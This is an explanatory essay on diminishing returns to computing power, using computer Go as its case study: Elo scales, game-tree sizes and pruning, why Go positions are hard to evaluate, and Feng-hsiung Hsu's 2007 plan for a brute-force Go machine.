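# Diminishing returns to computing power, and the case of brute-force Go

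## What does it mean for returns to computing power to diminish?

Returns to computing power diminish when each additional unit improves the result by less than the one before. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected long records of computing power and performance for chess programs, Go programs, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, performance rose by equal steps only when computing power multiplied. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a certain gain in a program's rating, and the next gain of that size took another tenfold increase.

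For decades, the board game Go was the standard example of a task that diminishing returns seemed to put out of computers' reach. The possible continuations of a game multiply so quickly that a program relying on search alone seemed to need far more hardware than anyone could build. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years, maybe longer, before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, whom many considered the best player of all time, by four games to one. Either the pessimistic calculations were wrong, or AlphaGo won by means they left out, and we need precise terms to tell which.

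Forecasters of AI care about diminishing returns because the price of computing has fallen fast and fairly predictably for a long time. To turn that trend into a date for some ability, a forecaster also needs to know how much more computing improves that ability. If the improvement is small, cheaper chips alone will bring capable AI slowly, and the date depends mostly on better algorithms or bigger budgets. Thompson and colleagues also worry about the price trend itself, because once chips stop getting cheaper, progress that needs exponentially more computing also needs exponentially more money.

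The writer Ramez Naam took the thought further. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence, he argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 times (the square root of two) as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 70 percent as intelligent as the AI that designed it, so self-improvement would peter out. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, on the website Gwern.net, quotes Naam's argument in order to dispute it. Ed Felten shared Naam's doubts about an "intelligence explosion" and used chess to argue for them on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

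### Linear, power-law and logarithmic returns

Returns are linear when output is proportional to computing power, C. They follow a power law when output is proportional to C raised to a fixed exponent. If that exponent is between 0 and 1, as in Naam's example, where it is 0.5, returns are sublinear, meaning that output grows by a smaller factor than computing power does. Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of C adds the same amount of output.

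| Kind of returns | 2 times the compute | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | output × 2 | output × 10 | output × 1,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | output × 1.41 | output × 3.16 | output × 31.6 |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | output × 1.07 | output × 1.26 | output × 2.0 |
| Logarithmic, 100 points per doubling | 100 points more | 332 points more | 997 points more |

In the last row, each doubling of computing power adds a fixed amount to output, while in the other rows it multiplies output. If computing power doubles every two years, output under logarithmic returns rises by 100 points every two years. Under a power law with exponent 0.5, output doubles every four years, so the absolute gains keep growing. Both count as diminishing returns. Economists usually assume a power law when they model how inputs produce outputs, and Thompson and colleagues present their logarithmic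 finding as a departure from it. They also found that computing power accounted for between 49 and 94 percent of the variation in performance, depending on the field. It can account for this much, even though one more unit of computing does very little for a modern machine, because the number of units has grown enormously.

"Diminishing returns" can also refer either to a falling marginal gain, where each unit of computing adds less than the last, or to a sublinear total, where twice the computing gives less than twice the output. Either can happen without the other. If a program scores 100 with no search and gains one point for every unit of computing, its marginal gain never falls, yet going from 100 units to 200 raises the score only from 200 to 300. The reverse can happen when a fixed amount is subtracted from output. If output is 10 less than the square root of computing power, the marginal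 gain always falls, but four times the computing (from 121 units to 484) raises output from 1 to 12.

People who study game programs often use "diminishing returns" in a stronger sense, to mean that each doubling of computing power adds less than the last. This is worse than logarithmic returns, where the gain per unit falls but the gain per doubling stays constant. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) reports diminishing returns in this stronger sense for Go programs.

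### Go, game trees and evaluation

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of an empty 19-by-19 grid. Black goes first, and either player may pass. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string, and the vacant points next to the string are its liberties. A string that loses its last liberty is captured and removed. Players may not recreate an earlier position of the whole board (the ko rule), which prevents them from recapturing the same stone forever. Play normally ends after two passes in a row, and the winner is the player with the higher total of stones on the board and empty points surrounded. In an even game, the American Go Association (AGA, 1991) gives White 7½ points, the komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first; the half point rules out draws. A weaker player may start with two to nine handicap stones on the board, so Go players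 often measure differences in strength in stones. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* sets all of this out in ten short rules, so it is easy to program a computer to play legally.

The mathematician Claude Shannon described the basic method for choosing a move in chess, which also applies to Go. The program searches a game tree, which has a branch from the current position for every legal move, then a branch from each resulting position for every reply, and so on. One move by one player is a ply, and the average number of legal moves in a position is the branching factor. With a branching factor of 10, searching four plies deep leads to 10,000 final positions, and searching six leads to a million. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated the branching factor of chess at about 30, so one move by each side multiplies the number of positions by roughly a thousand.

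A program that stops before the end of the game needs an evaluation function, a rule for scoring the positions where it stops. Shannon's rough version for chess gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, took off half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1.

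Search and evaluation can substitute for each other. In Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, simple binary arithmetic is enough to determine who will win from any position, and engineers had already built a machine that played it perfectly without looking ahead. Chess has only approximate rules for judging a position. The poorer a program's evaluation function, the more it must search, and each extra ply multiplies the computation required by the branching factor.

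### Why the verdict depends on the scale

To speak of returns at all, one needs a measure of playing strength, and for games the usual one is the Elo rating. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the expected score divided by what is left over for the opponent: the odds are 10^(D/400). So 400 points mean odds of ten to one, and 100 points mean odds of 1.78 to one. In Go, where komi rules out draws, these are plainly the odds of winning.

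If a program gains exactly 100 Elo with each doubling of its computing power, and plays a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start, each doubling multiplies its odds by 1.78. Since 1.78 is 2^0.83, the odds grow as computing power to the power 0.83. The table shows the odds alongside search depth, using David Levy and Monty Newborn's estimate, cited by Grace, that a chess program must run six times as fast to search one ply deeper.

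| Compute | Extra plies (chess) | Elo gained | Odds against the fixed opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 0.4 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 10 times | 1.3 | 332 | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 | 997 | 310 to 1 | 99.7% |

A thousandfold increase in hardware looks disappointing when measured in plies and like slow, steady progress when measured in Elo. The same program's odds of winning grow nearly linearly with computing power, while its expected score barely changes because it is already close to 100 percent.

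The exponent for the odds is the Elo gained per tenfold increase in computing power, divided by 400. Thompson and colleagues found gains of 242 points per tenfold increase in chess and 246 in Go, so the exponent is near 0.6 for both. Their records span programs from different decades, however, so these gains reflect better software as well as faster hardware. At 400 Elo per tenfold increase, or about 120 per doubling, the exponent would be 1 and the odds would grow linearly with computing power.

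Grace argues that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. Her chess illustration is a little confusing because it mixes different horizontal axes. She writes that doubling a program's speed makes the levels searched grow logarithmically, the positions examined exponentially and the Elo rating linearly. Against the number of doublings, positions grow exponentially, while levels and rating both grow linearly. Against raw speed, positions grow linearly, while levels and rating grow logarithmically. Her example from machine translation is easier to follow. Accuracy had been rising by fewer percentage points, but a point gained at around 90 percent arguably adds more to the software's usefulness than a point gained at around 30 percent.

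Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so it makes no sense to ask whether a program's rating has doubled. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of 0.05 for both games, but it's best not to rely on that number because it would change if the scale had a different zero point.

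The claim that returns diminish is meaningful even though a suitable relabelling of the vertical axis can straighten any rising curve. First, people usually want something in particular from the output, and that fixes the scale. Grace suggests that for someone asking whether self-improvement would accelerate exponentially, the interesting measure of output is probably the same one used for the inputs. Second, we can ask how much more computing power it would take to get from one level of play to another, and the answer is a multiple of C, whatever the units of strength. A program that trails the world champion by 1,500 Elo needs 15 doublings at 100 Elo per doubling, or about 33,000 times the computing power. At 50 Elo per doubling it needs 30, or about a billion times. If the price of computing halves every two years, the wait on a fixed budget is thirty years in the first case and sixty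 in the second. A modest error in the gain per doubling, or a gain that shrinks along the way, can therefore shift a forecast by decades.

### Three meanings of "brute-force Go"

The phrase "brute force" has been used loosely from the start. Shannon applied it to his own proposals, including the selective ones, which he thought relied too much on calculation and too little on analysis of the position. In discussions of Go, it refers to at least three procedures whose computing requirements are largely unrelated.

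The most literal form of brute force is to search every continuation to the end of the game. Such a program plays perfectly, and it needs no evaluation function because the rules determine who has won. Shannon calculated how long this would take in chess. With a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 moves a side, there are about 10¹²⁰ variations, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, far too long for any plausible improvement in chips to make the search practical.

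A program can also search every move to a fixed depth and apply an evaluation function to the resulting positions. Shannon called this a type A strategy. Three moves by each side in chess produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one position per microsecond, and he expected such a program to be slow and weak. He preferred a type B strategy, which follows only the promising lines. He turned out to be too pessimistic about type A in chess. Brute force became very successful from the 1970s on, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, with the help of alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip moves that cannot change the result. A fixed-depth search is feasible if the depth is small enough, and how well it plays depends on that depth and on the quality of the evaluation function.

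In the loosest usage, brute force means giving an existing Go program more simulations per move. From 2006 the leading programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games from the current position and spends more of these playouts on moves that have done well so far. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, note that the method has spread to other games, particularly those that lack a trustworthy evaluation function. Its search is highly selective, so strictly speaking it isn't brute force. But anyone can double the number of playouts and measure the gain in strength. Grace reports tests of this kind, and they are the source of the gain of around 100 Elo per doubling in the worked example. The tests don't measure how much computing power it would take to search Go to the end. That search is infeasible, but this doesn't tell us how strong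 a program could become with a million times more playouts.

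## Why does searching every move in Go cost so much?

### Searching to the end of the game

Estimates for Go usually assume about 250 legal moves a turn and a game of 150 turns. That gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible lines of play, compared with Shannon's estimate of 10¹²⁰ for chess. At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the number for Go to its square root, which is still about 10¹⁸⁰.

Black can put the first stone on any of 361 points, White then has 360 left, and so on. If nobody captures anything, the first 150 turns allow 361 × 360 × … × 212 sequences, or about 10³⁶⁸. Games between people tend to run longer than that. *Computer Go*, a 2001 survey by Bouzy and Cazenave, puts the typical length at about 250 moves and the size of the game tree at 10⁴⁰⁰. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* gives 250 options a turn and about 350 turns, which would make the tree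 10⁸³⁹. These rough estimates cover only games of sensible length. The rules permit far longer ones, and according to American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (2016), the number of possible games exceeds a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

Many lines of play lead to the same position, so a program could avoid a lot of repeated work by storing its results. How much it could save depends on the number of positions. Each of the board's 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷². An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of same-colored stones is next to an empty point. Tromp gives the exact number of legal positions in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*. It is close to 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, or about 1.2 percent of all arrangements. There are far more possible games than positions, even on a tiny board.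 A two-by-two board has 57 legal positions, but *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) reports 386,356,909,593 possible games on it. However, the ko rule means that the legal moves can depend on how the game reached a position, so storing one result per position isn't always enough.

Suppose each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had examined one Go position every Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, far faster than any real computer could work) since the Big Bang. Together they would have examined about 10¹⁴¹ positions. A perfectly pruned search would have to examine 10¹⁸⁰ lines, which is 10³⁹ times that number, and the number of legal positions is about 10²⁹ times that number.

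A program can prove that a move is best without visiting every legal position, so the comparison with the number of legal positions is less conclusive than it looks. If pruning also cut that number to its square root, about 10⁸⁵ positions would remain. That is within the yardstick, but the program would have to remember more positions than there are atoms in the observable universe. A machine that examined 10¹⁸ positions a second would need more than 10⁵⁹ years.

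A cleverer method might avoid searching the tree, but in 1983 J. M. Robson proved that under the basic ko rule, the time any method needs for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. His proof concerns perfect play on ever larger boards, so it does not establish how hard it is to play well on a 19 by 19 board.

### Searching to a fixed depth

A program that stops after a set number of plies avoids these astronomical numbers, but how much computation it needs still depends heavily on pruning. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) illustrates alpha-beta pruning with a tree three plies deep, in which each player chooses between two moves at every turn. White moves, Black replies, White moves again, and the program scores the eight final positions from White's point of view.

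| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two follow-ups | White's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | second | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | first | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | second | 3, 2 | 3 |

The program works down from the top. Black's first reply to A holds White to 5. In the next row the program finds a 6, so White can get at least 6 and Black will prefer the first reply. The program can skip the position worth 1, because no score there could change the result. Move A is therefore worth 5. After B, Black's second reply holds White to 3, so White plays A. The program has still scored seven of the eight positions, so it has saved little work.

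The program would have saved more by looking at Black's better reply to B first. White gets at most 3 from that reply, less than the 5 that A guarantees, so the program can reject B and skip the whole row with the 9 and the 7. It then needs only five scores.

The program must evaluate at least five final positions in this tree. To show that White can get at least 5, it needs only one good white move at each turn but must check every black reply, which takes two final positions (worth 5 and 6). To show that White can't get more than 5, it must check every white move but needs only one good black reply to each, which takes four (worth 5, 4, 3 and 2). Both proofs use the position worth 5, so the total is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

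The same reasoning works for larger trees. Each proof branches only on one player's turns, and those make up half the plies. With W moves per turn and a depth of D plies, Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that the smallest possible number of final positions is

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the two kinds of bracket mean rounding up and rounding down. At an even depth this is about twice W^(D/2), and W^(D/2) is the square root of the full tree's W^D. People usually ignore the factor of two and say that alpha-beta reduces the branching factor to its square root, or that it doubles the depth a program can reach with the same work. The rule describes the best case. It requires the program to try the best move first everywhere, and a program that knew the best move wouldn't need to search. Real programs get part of the way by trying likely moves first, such as captures.

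Published averages for the branching factor range from about 30 to 40 in chess and from 200 to 250 in Go. The table below uses 38 for chess and 200 for Go, with ideal pruning and the factor of two left out.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Lines at 12 plies, no pruning | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Lines at 12 plies, ideal pruning | 3 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Computing power for one more ply | 6.2 times | 14 times |
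| Depth gained per doubling | 0.38 ply | 0.26 ply |
| Computing power to go from 12 to 20 plies | 2.1 million times | 1.6 billion times |

With ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by the square root of the branching factor, b. For chess the square root is 6.2, which agrees well with Levy and Newborn's estimate of six. A doubling of computing power therefore buys

extra plies = log 2 / log √b = 2 log 2 / log b

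which gives 0.38 for chess and 0.26 for Go. Eight more plies in Go cost 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times the hardware. That is nearly 31 doublings, or about 61 years if computing power doubles every two years.

A doubling of computing power therefore adds about two thirds as much search depth in Go as in chess. Searching 12 plies requires about 21,000 times as much computing in Go as in chess, or some 14 doublings, which would take 29 years at the same pace. So if a Go program needed only to search as deeply as a good chess program, the size of the tree would account for a delay of decades. A forecast of a century or more is justified only if Go requires much deeper search or if the search wouldn't work even at that depth.

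### Why a Go position is hard to score

A chess program can get a usable score by counting pieces. Marsland notes that chess evaluation functions normally give material more weight than all positional factors. Hans Berliner, a computer chess expert at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why in the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997): at world-championship level, the loss of a single pawn can decide the game perhaps 99 percent of the time. He added that a Go player can lose a whole battle at the edge of the board and still be far from losing the game.

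All stones in Go are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will live. A group is a set of stones of one colour that survive or die together. It is safe if it has two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it, because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group is usually dead, even though its stones are still on the board, if it can't make two eyes, join a safe group or win a fight against its attackers.

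Bouzy and Cazenave first consider an evaluation function that gives Black a point for each black stone and each empty point with only black neighbours, and scores White the same way. This is accurate once the players have removed every dead stone and filled in every boundary. Programs take about 720 moves to reach that stage on a full-size board, whereas human players stop after about 250, when they agree about which stones are dead. A program that relied on this function would therefore have to search hundreds of plies beyond the point where people stop.

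To score positions earlier, a program needs to recognise dead groups. Bouzy's program Indigo first works out which strings belong together. Checking whether the opponent can cut two neighbouring strings apart can take two small searches, one with each player moving first. Indigo then estimates the space in and around each group, counts its eyes and compares it with neighbouring enemy groups. If a group has too few eyes, too little room, no friendly group to join and no enemy neighbour it can beat, Indigo treats it as dead and gives its area to the opponent. It then examines the board again, because the death of one group can change the prospects of others. It adds up the points only when it finds no more dead groups.

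In chess, the search calls the evaluation function, but in Go the evaluation function also has to run searches of its own at every final position of the main search. Bouzy and Cazenave conclude that this makes evaluation too slow for ordinary tree search. Any estimate that assumes a Go program can search as fast as a chess machine therefore overstates the Go program's speed.

All this work still doesn't produce a reliable score. Thomas Wolf's program GoTools could solve life-and-death problems as well as the best amateurs, but only for completely enclosed groups with at most 13 empty points. Groups in real games are often open on one side or interact with other weak groups. Judging each area separately can also give the wrong score. Müller's *Counting the Score* shows a position with two white corner territories, each safe on its own, in which a single black move threatens both and White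 can answer only one of the threats. Müller also found that a program that scored only territory played greedily and overextended itself. Many good moves barely change the territorial score, and a move that guards against a hidden threat may even seem to lower it.

These mistakes are large compared with the komi, which is only 7½ points. If a program counts a dead group covering 15 points as alive, its score is off by 30, because it gives those 15 points to the wrong player.

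Searching deeper helps little when the final positions have the wrong scores. In the small tree above, suppose the position with a score of 3 should have had an 8, because the program scored a living white group as dead. Move B would then be worth 8 and White should play it, but the program plays A, even though it searched the tree perfectly. Searching one ply deeper gives the program sixteen final positions instead of eight, but it scores them with the same faulty function. If the group's fate takes another twenty moves to settle, most of the new scores will contain the same mistake. Deeper search does help when it reaches the end of a fight, because the program no longer has to guess who wins, but in Go searching eight more plies takes 1.6 billion times as much computation.

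Chess programs have a milder version of this problem, called the horizon effect. In Marsland's example, a program is about to lose its queen but can delay the loss by giving up four pawns, one after another. An eight-ply search ends just before the queen is captured, so the program scores the position as if giving up the pawns had saved the queen. Chess programmers reduce the problem by having the program follow captures until the position is quiet before scoring it. Go has fewer quiet positions because several fights are usually under way at once in different parts of the board.

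The small board gives some evidence that evaluation, rather than tree size, was the main obstacle. Bouzy and Cazenave put the game tree of 9-by-9 Go at 10⁸⁵, well below their 10¹²³ for chess. If tree size were decisive, programs should have played 9-by-9 Go at least as well as chess, but in 2001 they were far weaker than people at it. Researchers had already solved go-moku, in which players try to get five in a row on a 15-by-15 board, and its tree is about 10⁸⁰. Bouzy and Cazenave considered and rejected the explanation that few programmers had worked on 9-by-9 Go. Later results support them, since programs drew level with the best human players on the small board after programmers replaced the evaluation function with Monte Carlo tree search.

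### What experts concluded before 2006

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good expected Go to be harder to program than chess, because its principles seemed more qualitative and depended more on judgement. By 1993 the size of the game tree was another reason for doubt. Bernd Brügmann's *Monte Carlo Go* called the tree "prohibitively large for tree searches" and argued that knowledge of the game determined how well a Go program played, while chess programs relied mostly on search.

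It is unclear who first turned this into an argument about hardware, but The New York Times set it out in full in July 1997, two months after IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The article considered a 14-ply search in Go, which it called seven plies because it counted a move and its reply as one (the paper later printed a correction). Pruning would leave about 10¹⁶ positions, as the square-root rule predicts for 200 moves a turn. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, each move would take a year and a half. According to the article, even that search would give the computer no significant advantage over a human opponent, because the program couldn't tell which of the resulting positions were good.

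David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and that a program had to play "smart like a person". His program recognised some 1,100 patterns of stones and about 200 strategic ideas, and used them to narrow roughly 200 legal moves to five or ten. Handtalk, another leading program, considered about four moves at the whole-board level and did little search.

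Programs built this way were still very weak. In 1998 Janice Kim beat Handtalk after giving it a handicap of more than twenty stones, and Müller beat The Many Faces of Go after giving it 29. Ordinary handicaps stop at nine. Given these results, it was reasonable to think that programs were a long way from matching top human players.

Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that brute-force search of the whole board would be inefficient even with more powerful computers, because so many legal moves in Go are plainly bad. They wanted programmers to reverse the chess approach by concentrating on evaluation and on proposing good moves, and using search only to check the results. Müller also called for better evaluation, including estimates of the chance of winning rather than the expected score. A player who is behind should gamble on a risky attack that a player who is ahead should avoid, and a program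 that only maximises its score can't get both cases right.

Most of the forecasts that gave dates were informal. Hut's was a hundred years. A $1.4 million prize for a program that could beat a human champion was due to expire in 2000, and the New York Times joked that programmers hoped for an extension of another century or two. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the champion draughts program Chinook, told IEEE Spectrum in 2014 that ten years earlier he hadn't expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime.

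These pessimists had good arguments against searching the whole tree, and sound reasons to doubt that a chess-style search would work with the evaluation functions they had. They had much weaker support for their belief that programmers would have to supply the missing judgement themselves, rule by rule. Brügmann's program was given only the rules of Go. It chose moves by playing out random games, and it reached about 25 kyu, a beginner's level, on the small board. By 2001 Bouzy and Cazenave had reported that a very simple program of this kind beat much more complex ones on that board. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, also disputed the case against brute force itself. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he proposed to beat the best players with fast, purpose-built hardware.

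## Could purpose-built hardware have made brute force work?

In October 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that Deep Blue's method would produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. Hsu says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that he came to computer chess as a hardware designer, attracted by a problem in which speed mattered. For Go, he proposed combining much faster chips with two ways of reducing the computation needed. He gave a figure for each part of the plan, so we can calculate how much depends on each.

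### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue had 60 workstations, each with eight chess chips on a card, according to Hsu in IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*. Each chip could search up to 2.5 million positions a second, so the 480 chips could in theory have searched 1.2 billion. Communication between the chips and uneven sharing of the work reduced this to a sustained 200 million. The machine typically looked 12 plies ahead in every line and 40 or more in selected lines. Hsu put the pruned 12-ply tree at about 4 billion positions, which would take 20 seconds to search at the sustained speed.

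Deep Blue scored a position by adding up material and positional factors, more than 8,000 of them according to the Chinese-language magazine 數理人文. Hsu still thought it probably judged a single position no better than a middling amateur. It beat Kasparov because it could judge so many positions.

Hsu's trust in speed had a precedent in chess. In the 1970s David Slate and Larry Atkins believed that their brute-force program, Chess 4.x, played like a typical keen tournament player. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players who would beat a typical keen tournament player nine times out of ten. Most chess programmers had favoured selective search until then, and Hsu thought that the Go programmers of 2007 were making the same mistake.

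### Hsu's plan for Go

To shrink the tree, Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning to alpha-beta. Before trying the legal moves in a position, the program has the player to move pass, and searches the result less deeply than usual. The best move should be worth at least as much as doing nothing, so *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008) treats the score after the pass as a lower bound on the value of the position. If this bound is so high that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program stops searching it. In Hsu's example, a player has just won the opponent's queen. If the opponent can't hit back even after the player skips a turn, the program doesn't need to look for the player's best move.

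Hsu wrote that this appears to reduce the branching factor to about its fourth root, provided the program also uses null moves inside the shallower searches. He gave no derivation, but there is a simple one. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, the tree branches only on the turns of the player who is behind, so the work in Go multiplies by 200 every two plies. Suppose a pass is always good enough for the player who is ahead, and the program searches two plies less deeply after each pass. The pass and the reply use up two plies and the reduction removes two more, so the work multiplies by 200 only every four plies. A 12-ply search then has 200³, or 8 million, final positions, compared with 200⁶, or 64 trillion, for alpha-beta alone. This is a best case, because the player has to stay ahead despite passing turn after turn.

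Evaluation was the other problem. Hsu estimated that a program might have to search 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions to determine whether one group lives or dies, and a typical game can easily have more than ten such groups at once. A program can search independent groups one at a time, so ten of them would require at most 10 million positions. But if all the groups affect each other, the numbers of positions multiply, and Hsu put the total at around a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰.

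Hsu's remedy was to cache the result of each life-and-death search, along with a map of the points on the board that the result depends on. The program can then reuse the result anywhere in the tree as long as nothing on those points has changed. If the maps of different groups don't overlap, a new stone can invalidate at most one stored result, so the program has to repeat at most one search. Hsu thought it conceivable that evaluating a final position would then require examining only 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions in total.

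Hsu argued that a single modern chip could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions a second. Combining 480 of these chips would give at least another factor of 100, and ten years of progress in chipmaking would give a further factor of 100. Together these gains multiply Deep Blue's speed by a million, to 2 × 10¹⁴ positions a second. Hsu's own figure was "more than 100 trillion", or 10¹⁴.

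### How long each move would take

The table assumes a search of 12 plies with 200 legal moves a turn. The time per move is the number of final positions, multiplied by the number of positions searched to evaluate each one, divided by 10¹⁴ positions a second. For example, alpha-beta alone with the smallest evaluation search (1,000 positions) takes 6.4 × 10¹³ × 1,000 / 10¹⁴ = 640 seconds.

| Size of tree | Final positions | 1,000 positions per evaluation | 1,000,000 per evaluation | 10⁶⁰ per evaluation (no caching) |
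|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal null-move pruning | 8 × 10⁶ | 0.00008 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 2.5 × 10⁴⁵ years |
| As large as Deep Blue's in chess | 4 × 10⁹ | 0.04 seconds | 40 seconds | 10⁴⁸ years |
| Ideal alpha-beta pruning alone | 6.4 × 10¹³ | 11 minutes | 7.4 days | 2 × 10⁵² years |
| No pruning | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 billion years | 1.3 trillion years | 10⁶⁶ years |

Hsu claimed only that his machine could search a tree as large as Deep Blue's, which is 500 times larger than the tree ideal null-move pruning would leave. Even a tree that size would take at most 40 seconds per move to search if caching worked as he hoped. In a 250-move game, the machine's 125 moves would take less than an hour and a half.

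If null-move pruning fails, the outcome depends on how many positions each evaluation requires. At 1,000 positions per evaluation, a move takes 11 minutes, and four more doublings of speed would bring it down to 40 seconds. At a million positions, a move takes a week, and getting it down to 40 seconds would take 14 doublings. If caching fails and all the groups interact, no conceivable hardware is fast enough.

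Even much weaker interaction between groups would make brute force impractical. Suppose that ten groups interact only in pairs, and that each group on its own requires searching a million positions. Each of the five pairs then requires searching 10¹² positions, and with a tree as large as Deep Blue's, the machine would need more than six years for a move.

Errors in the hardware estimate matter far less. A hundredfold gain in ten years implies that speed doubles every 18 months. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* gives a doubling time of two years for the number of transistors on a chip. If speed grew at that rate, the gain would be only 32-fold. And if the 480 new chips worked together no more efficiently than Deep Blue's did, at a sixth of their peak speed, they would be 80 times as fast as one chip, not 100. With both corrections, the machine would search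 about 5 × 10¹³ positions a second, so the times in the table would double.

Hsu's gut feeling was that, with some optimisation, searching a trillion positions a second would be enough, and that university students could then build the machine from cheaper, reprogrammable chips. At that speed, all the times in the table would be 100 times longer. A tree as large as Deep Blue's would take 40 seconds only if the average evaluation required searching no more than 10,000 positions.

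### Is null-move pruning sound in Go?

The method suits Go better than chess in one respect. Some chess positions are lost only because the player has to move, and a program that tests a pass will wrongly rate them as safe. Go players are allowed to pass, so the problem doesn't arise.

Go programmers who had tried null-move pruning were still sceptical when they discussed Hsu's article on the computer-go mailing list, in Joshua Shriver's thread *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007). Erik van der Werf, whose doctoral thesis was *AI techniques for the game of Go* (2004), had run many experiments with his program Magog. Null-move pruning made Magog's search trees significantly smaller but consistently made the program play worse. Magnus Persson's program Viking searched more deeply with null moves, but he never saw it become stronger. He acknowledged that his implementation might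 have been at fault.

Don Dailey and Rémi Coulom, who also wrote Go programs, blamed the shallower search after the pass. Threats in Go often take many moves to carry out, so a search that stops two plies early may miss the punishment for passing. If it does, the program will discard a position it should have examined.

Eric Boesch, another contributor, argued that the method might prune little even when it gives the right answers. A pass is good enough only if the opponent has already wasted the equivalent of a whole move. Boesch estimated that for roughly the first 20 moves of a game, an average move is worth more than two thirds as much as the best one. A player making average moves therefore loses less than a third of a move each turn and takes more than three turns to fall a whole move behind. By then the search has used at least six of its 12 plies. Pruning close to the final positions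 also saves little, because little search is left to skip. By this argument, the fourth-root saving is unattainable in the opening, although it may be more realistic in sharp fights, where a bad move loses much more.

Hsu's machine would have worked out the fate of every group before scoring a position. Neither van der Werf nor Persson described a program that did this. Better evaluation could reveal some of the threats that a shallow search misses. Dailey thought it possible but unlikely that null moves would become workable with an evaluation function that recognised urgent threats.

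### Can a program reuse its results?

Chess programmers already knew Hsu's caching idea as the "method of analogy". In jshriver's forum thread *Deep Blue rehash and a possible Deep Go*, one programmer traced it to a book by Mikhail Botvinnik and another to the Russian program Kaissa. According to Hsu, the method made the chess tree three or four times smaller, but storing and checking the results slowed the program down by as much. It worked only for very short lines or lines made up mostly of forced moves. After more than a ply or so of unforced play, the squares that could affect the result covered most of the board, so almost any change could invalidate it.

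Hsu expected caching to work better in Go because the board is much larger and most fights occupy a small part of it. A program could therefore reuse a result many more times before a nearby move made it obsolete. He also suggested that special hardware could do the bookkeeping.

Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that he had underestimated how closely local positions depend on their surroundings. The program would need to track which stored results were still valid, and this could itself take a lot of time. In a ko fight, for example, the ko rule stops a player from recapturing at once, so the player first tries to make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. The winner may be the player with more threats left anywhere on the board. A stored result for such a group therefore depends on much of the board, and many distant moves can invalidate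 it.

Hsu's estimate for a single group is also doubtful when the group isn't enclosed. Boesch gave the example of one black stone in the centre of an empty board. Any Go player knows that it can live, but he bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer. He had seen a similar problem with MadLab, a program for solving local fights. On many harder problems, it found the key move but then had trouble proving that the rest worked, which people found easy. In chess, winning a queen is usually proof enough, but Go has no equally simple sign that a fight is over.

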